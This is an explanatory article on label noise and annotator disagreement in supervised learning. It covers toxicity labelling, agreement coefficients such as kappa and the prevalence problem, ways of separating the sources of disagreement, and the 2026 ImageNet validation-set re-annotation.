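# Label Noise and Annotator Disagreement in Supervised Learning

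## What labels are and why annotators disagree

Supervised learning trains a computer program, called a model, on examples paired with answers, such as an X-ray with a diagnosis or an email with the word "spam". Training adjusts the model until its own answers are close to the supplied ones, which are called labels. The annotators that assign these labels include crowd workers paid by the item, physicians and, increasingly, language models.

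A label records an annotator's judgement, and annotators can judge the same item differently. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 Instagram comments that five crowd workers had each graded for severity as bullying. All five chose the same grade for only 4.1 percent of the comments. Anyone training a model on such data has to decide how to handle the disagreement in the other 95.9 percent, and that decision affects what the model learns.

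To build a toxicity classifier, a program that flags abusive comments, a website might collect several thousand old comments and have ten annotators mark each one "toxic" or "not toxic". For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered at least ten judgements on each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Perspective API, a free service that gives any short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, grew out of this collaboration between Wikipedia's parent foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. It will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

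### From the comment to the test score

Labelling begins with a scheme: the categories, their definitions, the instructions and the interface. Wulczyn and colleagues asked annotators "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" and offered separate boxes for an attack on the recipient, an attack on a third party, a quoted attack and some other kind. They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. The instructions can differ from the definition. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that its instructions to annotators let either condition suffice. The model therefore learned from labels made under instructions that count a rude joke as toxic even if it would drive nobody away, which the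 public definition does not.

A project's annotator pool is the group of people who label its data, and screening shapes that pool before labelling begins. On the Wikipedia project, each candidate answered ten test questions, and the roughly 2 percent who scored below 70 percent were removed. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the test removed careless people but would also have removed anyone who consistently read the test comments differently from the researchers.

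A project must convert the ten labels for each comment into a form that a training procedure can use. A majority vote produces one aggregated label. Alternatively, an arbiter can decide the split cases or the annotators can discuss them, and both are called adjudication. A project can also preserve the split as a soft label. If seven of ten annotators saw an attack, the soft label is [0.3, 0.7], whereas a majority vote would give [0, 1].

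The project trains the model on most of these comments, then tests it by comparing its output with the labels on the rest. The test labels usually come from the same annotators answering the same question, which limits what a good score can prove. If the instructions led everyone to mark sarcasm as abuse, the model will do the same and the test will count it as correct. Something similar happened with Perspective API. Other researchers' test sets were often derived from its annotation scheme, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that agreement with those test sets demonstrated only fidelity to the scheme.

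Many of the decisions involved in producing labels go unrecorded. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had run or worked on labelling projects. They found that teams often treat such decisions as defaults.

### Where "ground truth" comes from

Machine learning practitioners call the labels they treat as correct "ground truth", whether or not they are correct. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the phrase to American documents on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. One of them required hourly weather reports, airport logs and photographs of every target, so that analysts could compare what the aircraft's sensors had recorded with what had been there. The first published use, from 1965, was about planets, where space scientists would need some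 direct surface observations to calibrate their remote sensors.

Civilian remote sensing worked in the same way. A scanner on an aircraft recorded the light that a field reflected, somebody walked to the field and wrote down "corn", and the note determined how that pattern of light was interpreted. Hoffer (1971) reported in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* that the term "ground truth" had already fallen out of favour, partly because fieldwork mistakes had made some ground truth false. Hoffer preferred "surface observations".

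Still, a second visit could settle whether there was corn in the field. When the term "ground truth" moved into computer science, the checking data often became human judgements, and many tasks had no equivalent of a second visit. To check whether a comment is toxic, for example, one can only ask another person, whose answer is the same kind of evidence as the first annotator's.

The reference labels then depend on who defines the categories and who applies them. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, discuss a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and reached 74 percent accuracy. The researchers regrouped the same pixels into five coarser types, trained again and reached 92 percent. Which figure matters depends on whether five types are enough to choose a rover's landing site.

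### What a classifier learns from its labels

Most classifiers train by minimising cross-entropy loss. For each training comment, the model assigns a probability to every category. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded label, so the loss is large when the model confidently predicts a different label.

Take all comments of one kind, so alike that the model must give them the same output. Let p be the share of their recorded labels that are "toxic", and let q be the probability of "toxic" that the model states. Its average loss on these comments is

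L(q) = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

The slope of L is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which equals zero only at q = p, and the curve bends upwards everywhere, so q = p is the minimum. Because L depends on the recorded labels and not on whether the comments are actually toxic, training pushes the output towards P(recorded label | input), the probability that a comment like this one is labelled "toxic" in the data.

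Suppose seven of ten annotators call each comment of this kind toxic. If the training set keeps all ten labels, then p = 0.7 and the ideal output is 0.7. That output gives an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 1.39 for an output of 0.99. If the training set keeps only the majority label, all of these comments are labelled toxic, so p = 1 and the loss keeps falling as the output approaches 1. In practice, votes vary from comment to comment. If ten annotators are drawn at random for each comment from a pool in which 70 percent would say "toxic", a few comments get a "not toxic" majority, and the ideal output is about 0.95 when ties are excluded. The ideal outputs for the two datasets therefore differ by 0.25 or more, even though the annotators' opinions are the same.

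Wulczyn and colleagues trained models on both soft labels and majority-vote labels. They read a soft-label model's score as the predicted share of annotators who would see an attack, and a majority-vote model's score as the probability that a majority would. For their best-performing type of model, the soft-label version's ranking of comments matched the annotators' actual split more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.68 against 0.59.

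The derivation assumes that the family of models contains the true conditional probabilities, a condition that *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) states explicitly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) warns that if the family is too limited, even the model with the lowest loss can give probabilities that do not match any observed frequency.

A toxicity classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the comments it scores at 0.7 are labelled "toxic", but the result depends on which set of labels is used. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster of points. They trained a model on majority labels, then applied the standard correction for overconfidence, which rescales the model's outputs to fit held-out majority labels. The average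 calibration error fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' real split. To avoid this problem, *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) recommends comparing a model with the full spread of human judgements.

That is a better target, though it is still a set of labels. If 70 percent of annotators misread a friendly greeting in an unfamiliar dialect as an insult, a model that gives the greeting 0.7 is perfectly calibrated to its labels, even though the greeting is not an insult. Explaining such a score requires knowledge of the earlier stages. Jigsaw's own early tests found that Perspective API scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outside researchers could measure such disparities but could not trace them to a cause,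 because Jigsaw had documented neither its annotators' backgrounds nor its data sources.

### Five sources of disagreement

What, then, does a seven-to-three split mean? It could mean several things, and they call for different responses.

Some disagreement may come from mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who, through tiredness or distraction, marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in the next. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time. Not all of this inconsistency is carelessness, since a person who is torn between answers will also waver.

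Errors caused by a lack of expertise, by contrast, tend to recur when the annotator labels the same item again. In another of Chew and colleagues' examples, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true statement that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures.

Some items are ambiguous because they do not contain enough information for anyone to decide on a label. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a comment that contains a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that its former targets now use among themselves. Whether the comment is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the annotator cannot see.

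Unclear instructions are a fault in the scheme, and the same work gives an example from the task of marking names in text. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", annotators could sensibly mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation, and one line in the guidelines would settle it. There is no sharp boundary between unclear instructions and ambiguous items. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) treats ambiguity as an interaction between an item and the guidelines, so an item can stop being ambiguous when somebody writes a better rule. The reclaimed slur is harder to resolve, because annotators still don't know who the author is even when a rule specifies which label to use in that case.

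Finally, annotators may apply different standards. One annotator always labels "You're being ridiculous" as offensive, another never does, and both stand by their answers on later review. Neither has made a mistake. Disagreement that remains among careful annotators, because their standards differ or the item is open to more than one reading, is called human label variation and has become a research programme of its own.

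The mix of causes varies widely from one project to the next. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disagreements in datasets that mark names in text by cause. Changes in the guidelines caused 80 percent of the disagreements between the original and a cleaned version of an English dataset, while annotator errors caused 67 percent of those in a Bavarian sample. In *ToxiREX* (2026), which covers toxicity, annotators classified their own disagreements. Their answers initially matched exactly on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally right, the figure was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. A raw count of mismatches can therefore overstate how much annotators disagree, at least where a labeling scheme allows two correct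 answers.

Mistaking one source of disagreement for another can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who took widespread disagreement as a sign of bad work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, new annotators will disagree too.

### Random error and annotator bias

A second distinction cuts across the five sources, and it decides whether more labels will help.

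Random error has no preferred direction and affects each label independently. Slips are the standard example. If each of ten annotators has a 0.1 probability of marking a plainly harmless comment as toxic, the result will be a tie or a wrong majority on fewer than two such comments in a thousand. Averaging reduces this kind of error, which is the main reason to pay ten people to read the same comment.

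Annotator bias is a stable tendency to label in one direction. A strict annotator who is asked the same question five times will give five strict answers. Adding other annotators helps if some are lenient, because individual tendencies then partly cancel out. However, collecting more labels from the same pool of annotators cannot remove a tendency that the pool shares.

In the earlier example of the dialect greeting, 70 percent of the pool takes it for an insult. Ten annotators drawn from that pool produce a "toxic" majority about 85 percent of the time and a tie about 10 percent of the time. With 101 annotators, the majority is almost always "toxic". The extra labels reduce chance variation, but they also make the wrong answer almost certain. High agreement doesn't show that labels are correct either, since, as Harvey and colleagues stress, annotators can agree because they all misread the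 concept in the same way. Statistical models can partly separate annotators' individual tendencies from slips and from the difficulty of items, provided that the same people label many items and label some of them twice. But a misreading shared by the whole pool can't be detected from such data without comparing the labels with something outside the pool.

Labels for the greeting can be checked against the judgments of people who speak the dialect, but "You're being ridiculous" has no such obvious comparison group. Label noise is the gap between recorded and correct labels, so it presupposes a correct label. Where annotators differ only in their standards, a pool is biased relative to some other group or rule that the project has chosen as its reference. Wulczyn and colleagues faced this problem with their own data. Their 4,053 annotators agreed about as well as those in similar studies,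 but the researchers knew little about the annotators and conceded that Wikipedia's editors might define a personal attack differently.

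## Measuring agreement between annotators

Most projects that publish labels also publish a measure of annotator agreement. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to understand but does not account for agreement by chance. Two people who labelled comments as "toxic" or "not toxic" by tossing coins would agree on about half of them. If each instead marked a random 95 percent of the comments "not toxic", they would agree on about 90.5 percent.

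Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two annotators labelled independently, each using the categories at their own rates. p_e is the product of the two annotators' shares for each category, summed over all categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. It applies when the same two annotators have labelled every item using unordered categories.

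Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators, if every item has the same number of labels. An item's agreement is the share of its label pairs that match. A comment that seven of ten annotators call toxic has 45 pairs, of which 24 match, so its agreement is 53 percent. The average agreement over all items replaces p_o, and p_e is computed from the share of all labels that fall in each category.

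Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice when some labels are missing or the categories have an order. It compares the annotators' actual disagreement, D_o, with the amount that chance alone would produce, D_e, using the formula α = 1 − D_o/D_e. The researcher chooses how much each mismatch counts, so on a severity scale a gap of three grades can count for more than a gap of one. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients like alpha suit many language tasks better than kappa, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

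### The prevalence problem

Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and agree on 90. If each of them calls half the comments toxic, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. If they still agree on 90 but each calls only five comments toxic, p_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Kappa is so low because the two annotators never labeled the same comment "toxic". Every "toxic" label was on one of the ten comments they disagreed about. For anyone training a toxicity classifier, the kappa of −0.05 is a better guide to these labels than the 90 percent agreement.

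Even competent annotators can have a low kappa when one label is rare. Two annotators who each correctly label 95 percent of toxic comments and 95 percent of non-toxic ones, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 90.5 percent of comments regardless of how many are toxic. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the comments are toxic, but 0.45 if only 5 percent are. Comparing kappas from two datasets can therefore mislead when one has a much larger share of toxic comments.

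Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if nearly all the items fall into one category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary ophthalmologists who examined 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. On the left eyes, they agreed in 53 cases (88 percent), yet kappa was 0.18. They had both passed 52 eyes and both failed only one. When the researchers altered the data to split the agreements almost evenly between passes and fails, keeping the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The 95 percent confidence interval for the real data ran from −0.02 to 0.38, so 60 dogs were too few to tell modest agreement beyond chance from none.

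The problem affects all kappa-like measures, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, and statisticians have proposed several alternatives. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for two categories is 2p_o − 1, gives 0.77 for the dogs' left eyes. But it only rescales percent agreement, so it also gives 0.80 for the two annotators who never flagged the same comment. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists it as less sensitive to imbalance. AC1 is 0.89 for the same two annotators, so it too can be high when annotators never agree on a "toxic" label.

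A better remedy is to report agreement separately for each category. This is twice the number of items that both annotators put in the category, divided by the number of times the two annotators used it in total. For the dogs, agreement is 94 percent for passes and 22 percent for fails, and for the invented comments it is 95 percent for "not toxic" and zero for "toxic". Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting these figures alongside kappa, since a single coefficient can hide poor agreement on a rare but important category.

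### What agreement cannot show

In 1977, Landis and Koch published a scale for interpreting kappa, on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". Most of the medical imaging studies covered by *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* use this scale, although Landis and Koch had described it as an arbitrary benchmark for their own example. Similar rules are still used in machine learning. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as acceptable and 0.8 as strong, in line with what it calls general practice. No fixed threshold can be right for both the balanced and the unbalanced comments, because the two annotators who are right 95 percent of the time would score "almost perfect" on the balanced ones and only "moderate" on the unbalanced ones.

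Agreement coefficients measure reliability, which is the consistency of a measuring process, but they don't measure validity, which is whether the labels are correct. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with a mercury thermometer whose readings vary by 0.1°C and an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, and it would still be more reliable if its scale were printed two degrees too high, even though every reading would be wrong.

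If two annotators misread the dialect greeting from the earlier example in the same way and agree on every other comment, their kappa is exactly 1 despite the shared error. Kowalska and colleagues give a similar example from their own field, in which two examiners misread a grading guideline in the same way.

A low coefficient is ambiguous too, because slips, unclear instructions and differing standards all reduce it. Artstein warns that a coefficient for a whole dataset may hide differences between items and between annotators. He recommends using agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme. Exploring the data in this way requires more information than one label per person per item.

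### Consistency within one annotator

Having annotators label the same items twice is one source of such information, but few projects do so. In a 2022 search of an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (*Consistency is Key*, 2025) found only 56 that reported agreement between an annotator's earlier and later labels. More than half of these concerned machine translation.

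They also ran an experiment, which is the source of the 25 percent figure that Xu and Jurgens cite. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items from each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. The tasks were to decide whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to anything. Workers repeated their own label 74.2 percent of the time, with task averages from 69.2 percent for sentiment to 80.5 percent for reference. Even the most consistent worker repeated only 81.5 percent of their labels, so a few careless workers do not explain the result.

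Abercrombie and colleagues had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so workers probably change their answers less than a quarter of the time on ordinary data. The comparison with agreement between different workers is more informative. Different workers agreed 66.7 percent of the time, 7.5 percentage points less often than workers agreed with themselves. If each worker has a fixed probability of giving each answer to an item and answers independently each time, stable differences between workers added only those 7.5 points to the disagreement, and two copies of the same worker would still disagree on about a quarter of the items. If some workers remembered their earlier answers, the true gap is smaller.

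Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a way to sort disagreements by cause. If annotators contradict each other but not themselves, their standards probably differ. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or difficult, or the work careless. To test the scheme, two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications did not predict, to a statistically significant degree, how well annotators agreed with each other or with themselves. This is weak evidence against the scheme because the experts often disagreed on the classifications, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 across the four tasks.

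Abercrombie and colleagues also cite two studies in which annotators became less consistent as the time between rounds grew, from minutes to days or from a week to a month. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, then repeated the work at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's own attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it was not the cause. The study had only one annotator, so it cannot show how common such instability is.

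### Splitting variation into its sources

Chew and colleagues propose a statistical model for separating the causes of disagreement. It borrows from psychology and survey research, which treat an observed answer as a true value plus error. For annotator i labelling item j on occasion t, the tendency to give the correct label is

Y*_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

The term μ_j represents the item's true label. Item difficulty, β_j, affects everyone who labels the item. Annotator tendency, ρ_i, affects one person's labels across items, and may reflect a lack of expertise for the task. Situational noise, σ_ijt, covers temporary conditions such as tiredness and distraction. A logistic function converts the total into the probability of a correct label.

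This version assumes one true label per item. To allow for legitimate differences of interpretation, Chew and colleagues replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the stable difference between annotator i's reading of item j and the shared reading. Two annotators have different values of δ for a sarcastic remark if one finds it harmless and the other finds it offensive. If an annotator considers sarcasm offensive but regularly fails to notice it, the error is one of tendency, because the labels do not match the annotator's own standard.

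Estimating all these terms requires annotators to label many of the same items, and to label some of them more than once. If each person labels each item only once, an unusual label could be either a slip (σ) or a settled opinion (δ).

Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a dataset that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (*VariErr NLI*, 2024) built to distinguish errors from human label variation. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. They could give an item more than one label, and together they produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

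Chew and colleagues say that the second round came two months later, while the dataset's creators say only that the gap was at least a month. Each annotator saw all the label-explanation pairs without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. One item, for example, paired the premise that newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents each with the hypothesis that they could cost as much as $5. One annotator had answered "entailment", two "neutral" and one "contradiction". In the second round, the annotators who had answered "entailment" and "contradiction" both rejected their own answers. The one who had answered "entailment" accepted the explanation for "contradiction", as did one of the two who had answered "neutral".

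The explanations matter because annotators can choose the same label for different reasons. In a similar dataset, *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that this happened in about 13 percent of the data.

VariErr's annotators upheld 88.6 percent of their own label-explanation pairs. This is an easier test than the one Abercrombie and colleagues used, because annotators can accept an old explanation even when they are unlikely to choose the same label again. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after annotators' rejections of their own pairs were applied, and 0.69 for pairs that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of the last increase is automatic, since removing labels that other people reject tends to raise agreement. After the annotators reviewed their own pairs, an average of 1.5 different labels per item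 still remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues conclude that the original disagreement contained both errors and legitimate variation.

Chew and colleagues analysed these judgements under two definitions of error. Under the shared-truth definition, the correct label for an item is the one that received the most approving judgements in the second round, and any other label is an error. Under the individual-truth definition, a label is an error if the annotator who assigned it later rejected it. The table gives the estimated variance from each source on the log-odds scale.

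| Source of variation | Shared truth | Individual truth |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Annotator | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Trial | 0.05 | not estimated |

Under the shared-truth definition, a typical label had an 18 percent chance of being an error. The chance rose to 32 percent for an item one standard deviation harder than average, but only to 23 percent for an annotator one standard deviation more error-prone than average. Under the individual-truth definition, the choice of item made almost no difference, while annotators one standard deviation below and above average in error-proneness rejected about 2 percent and 21 percent of their own labels, respectively.

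A further analysis covered all the judgements annotators made of their own and each other's labels. The variance was 1.16 for the judge, 0.94 for the item, 0.23 for the pairing of author and judge, and 0.02 for the author of the label. Chew and colleagues conclude from the three analyses together that individual truths describe VariErr better than a single shared truth.

The figures don't support that conclusion very well. By the paper's own criteria, individual truth should produce much more variance from authors and pairings than from items, but the reverse was true in the analysis of judgements. The variance between judges stands out, which means that some people approved explanations more readily than others. This could also account for the 1.41 in the table, because under the individual-truth definition every author is also the judge. A strict judge can reject many explanations without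 reading the sentences differently from anyone else. The variance between pairings is better evidence of shared interpretations, but the 16 pairings include the four in which annotators judged themselves, so a preference for one's own explanations could produce some of it.

Four annotators are also too few to measure how much annotators vary. Even if their tendencies were known exactly and followed a normal distribution, a 95 percent confidence interval for the variance would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. One unusually self-critical person could account for much of the 1.41. The 500 items allow a more reliable estimate of the item variance, but they came from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the balance between the two variances might differ in an ordinary sample.

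Chew and colleagues also report that the odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items under shared truth, but about a third lower under individual truth. They take this as a sign that annotators found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. But they classed an item as ambiguous if annotators judged more than one label valid, so the measure comes from the same annotations as the errors. An item can only be ambiguous if somebody gave it a label other than the consensus one, which is an error under shared truth. And when annotators uphold their own minority label, that decision both helps to make the item ambiguous and counts as a correct label under individual truth. Both results therefore follow partly from the definitions. Chew and colleagues acknowledge the measure's source and call it a descriptive diagnostic, not a cause. Features of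 the text itself, such as sentence length and overlap in wording, had almost no predictive power.

Situational noise remains largely unmeasured. The two "trials" in the shared-truth analysis are two ways of scoring the same labels, one of which takes the explanation into account. Nobody labelled the items from scratch a second time, so the variance of 0.05 does not measure how often annotators make accidental mistakes.

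The model is still a useful guide to what data a project should collect. Chew and colleagues recommend that annotators label overlapping sets of items and label some items more than once, and that projects record who the annotators are. Such data could also improve estimates of each annotator's error rates, which some methods use to infer the true label. Even if no annotator labels the same item twice, a project can separate variation between items from variation between annotators. If items account for most of the variation and a single correct label is plausible, Chew and colleagues advise spending money on clearer instructions and on resolving ambiguous items.

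## How the labelling scheme shapes the labels

Before anyone labels an item, the labelling scheme already limits what a model can learn. If the scheme has a single category for insults, a model trained on the labels cannot learn to separate racist insults from other kinds, however many comments people label and however well they agree. If it allows only one label per item, it discards whatever else the annotator noticed. These effects are easiest to see in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because researchers have relabelled the same pictures several times under different rules.

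*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly competition, begun in 2010, to recognise hundreds of object categories in millions of images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen from 28.2 to 3.57 percent. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the competition became a measure of progress for the whole field. Papers on visual recognition still report accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images more often than any other figure.

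### One label for a crowded photograph

ImageNet's creators took its 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and found candidate images with search queries. Crowd workers then had to confirm that each image matched a proposed category. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the label therefore tends to reflect the search that found the image, even when something else dominates the picture. One validation photograph shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and several other objects with their own ImageNet categories. Its recorded label is "computer mouse", so a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong.

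The categories also overlap. A space bar is part of a keyboard, and "laptop" and "notebook computer" are near-synonyms. Suppose that half of all photographs of portable computers were labelled "laptop" and half "notebook computer", with nothing in the images to tell them apart. The ideal model would give each label a probability of 0.5, and whichever it chose would be wrong half the time, even with more photographs to train on. Other categories contain images that no longer fit the definition. "Tiger cat", for example, includes striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

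### The 2026 re-annotation

In August 2026 Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. They recruited and trained seven annotators aged 16 to 50. None was a professional expert in the subjects, although some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. Each annotator worked on groups of related categories. Before labelling a group, they looked through its images, wrote a working definition of each category in a shared table and settled doubtful cases with the researchers. They then drew a box around each object and could give an image as many labels as it needed. Software suggested boxes and likely categories, which the annotators could ignore.

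The researchers had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance by drawing on earlier studies of ImageNet's faults, but they had to revise the guidelines repeatedly. The first version required annotators to label every visible object. In a photograph of a balloon, an annotator who zoomed in could also find a minivan and its wheel, each only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from its surroundings. The labels therefore depended on how closely each annotator looked, so the researchers limited the rule to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Other questions also came up only after work had begun, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a reflection of a face as a face. The researchers responded by adding attributes that mark an object as a reflection or as a toy, drawing or other imitation.

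The original labels were wrong for 12.1 percent of the images. These are 1,886 images (3.8 percent of the total) that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories, and 4,150 others whose original label the annotators rejected. Some corrections needed evidence from outside the image. The annotators changed one snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", a species that looks almost identical to a non-expert, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

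Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3 percent of the images have more than one valid label. Four earlier relabelling projects had put this share between 11.0 and 21.6 percent, though not all of them covered every image. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original instruction to label everything. The share therefore depends partly on the labelling scheme, and it could change again because the annotators are still checking their work against the final guidelines.

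### What the new labels did to measured accuracy

The table compares accuracy under the original and new labels, excluding images with no valid category. Under the new labels, a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any valid label for the image.

| Model | Type | Original labels (%) | New labels (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Language model that accepts images | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
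| Qwen3-VL | Language model that accepts images | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |
| SigLIP2 | Trained to match images with text | 85.82 | 88.43 | +2.61 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised on ImageNet labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised on ImageNet labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |

EVA-02's total barely changed because a large gain and a large loss nearly cancelled out. On the 4,150 images with a rejected label and a valid new one, it gave about 1,400 correct answers that the old labels had counted as wrong. Yet its total rose by only about 24 images, so it must have lost at least 1,370 points on other images, and it could lose a point only by giving the rejected label. EVA-02 therefore reproduced at least a third of the labels that the annotators rejected, as one would expect of a model trained on other labels from the same procedure.

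The language models' gains should be treated with some caution. At least a quarter of GPT-5.4's gain came from images whose original label was still valid but for which the new scoring also accepted another label. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the software's suggestions may also have nudged annotators towards answers that models tend to give. In a stricter test, they cut the images into 38,628 crops, each containing exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 led SigLIP2-g, a larger version of SigLIP2, by 2.4 points on whole images but trailed it by a point on the crops. The crops put supervised models at a disadvantage because these models had trained on whole photographs, but the example shows that the ranking of models can depend on whether the scheme labels images or objects.

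In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had already cast doubt on the top scores. They collected new labels for the validation images and found that recent models had improved much less on these than on the original labels. The original labels were also no longer the best predictors of the new ones.

Datasets built from ImageNet inherit its problems, either because they reuse its labelled images or because they apply its categories to new ones. To estimate how common these problems are, Volkov and colleagues counted how often the labels contradicted GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g when the two models gave the same answer. The rate was 4.8 to 14.8 percent in six derived datasets, or 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate for the same categories in ImageNet. They infer that at least 2,861 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, one of the six datasets, have wrong labels.

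This "lower bound" is uncertain because it assumes that the two models make the same mistake equally often on every dataset, although some of the derived sets are collections of images chosen to be difficult. The comparison is also uneven. The ImageNet rate uses the new labels, which accept any valid object, while the other rates use each dataset's own labels, which can count a correct answer as an error if it names a second object. The errors clearly spread, but the multiples are probably too high. Benchmarks for language models also contain wrong answers.

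### The same tweets on different screens

ReImageNet changed the annotators, the tools and the rules at once. To isolate the effect of the labelling scheme, an experiment has to keep the items fixed and randomly assign annotators to different versions of the scheme. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Annotation Sensitivity* with 3,000 tweets and 917 crowd workers. All the workers read the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech, and each tweet received three labels under each of five layouts.

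| Layout | Labelled offensive (%) | Labelled hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

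The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, probably because annotators could tick one box and move on, whereas separate screens made them answer both questions. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they found less of whatever they looked for second, possibly because they were tired. Correcting for these effects with a general rule would be risky, since the single screen produced the most offensive-language labels in an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite.

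Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested each trained model on 750 other tweets labelled in all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2 percent after training on single-screen labels and 79.2 to 80.2 percent after training on the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1 to 70.4 percent. The differences were small, and models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from other layouts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that layout affects labels than that it affects the models trained on them.

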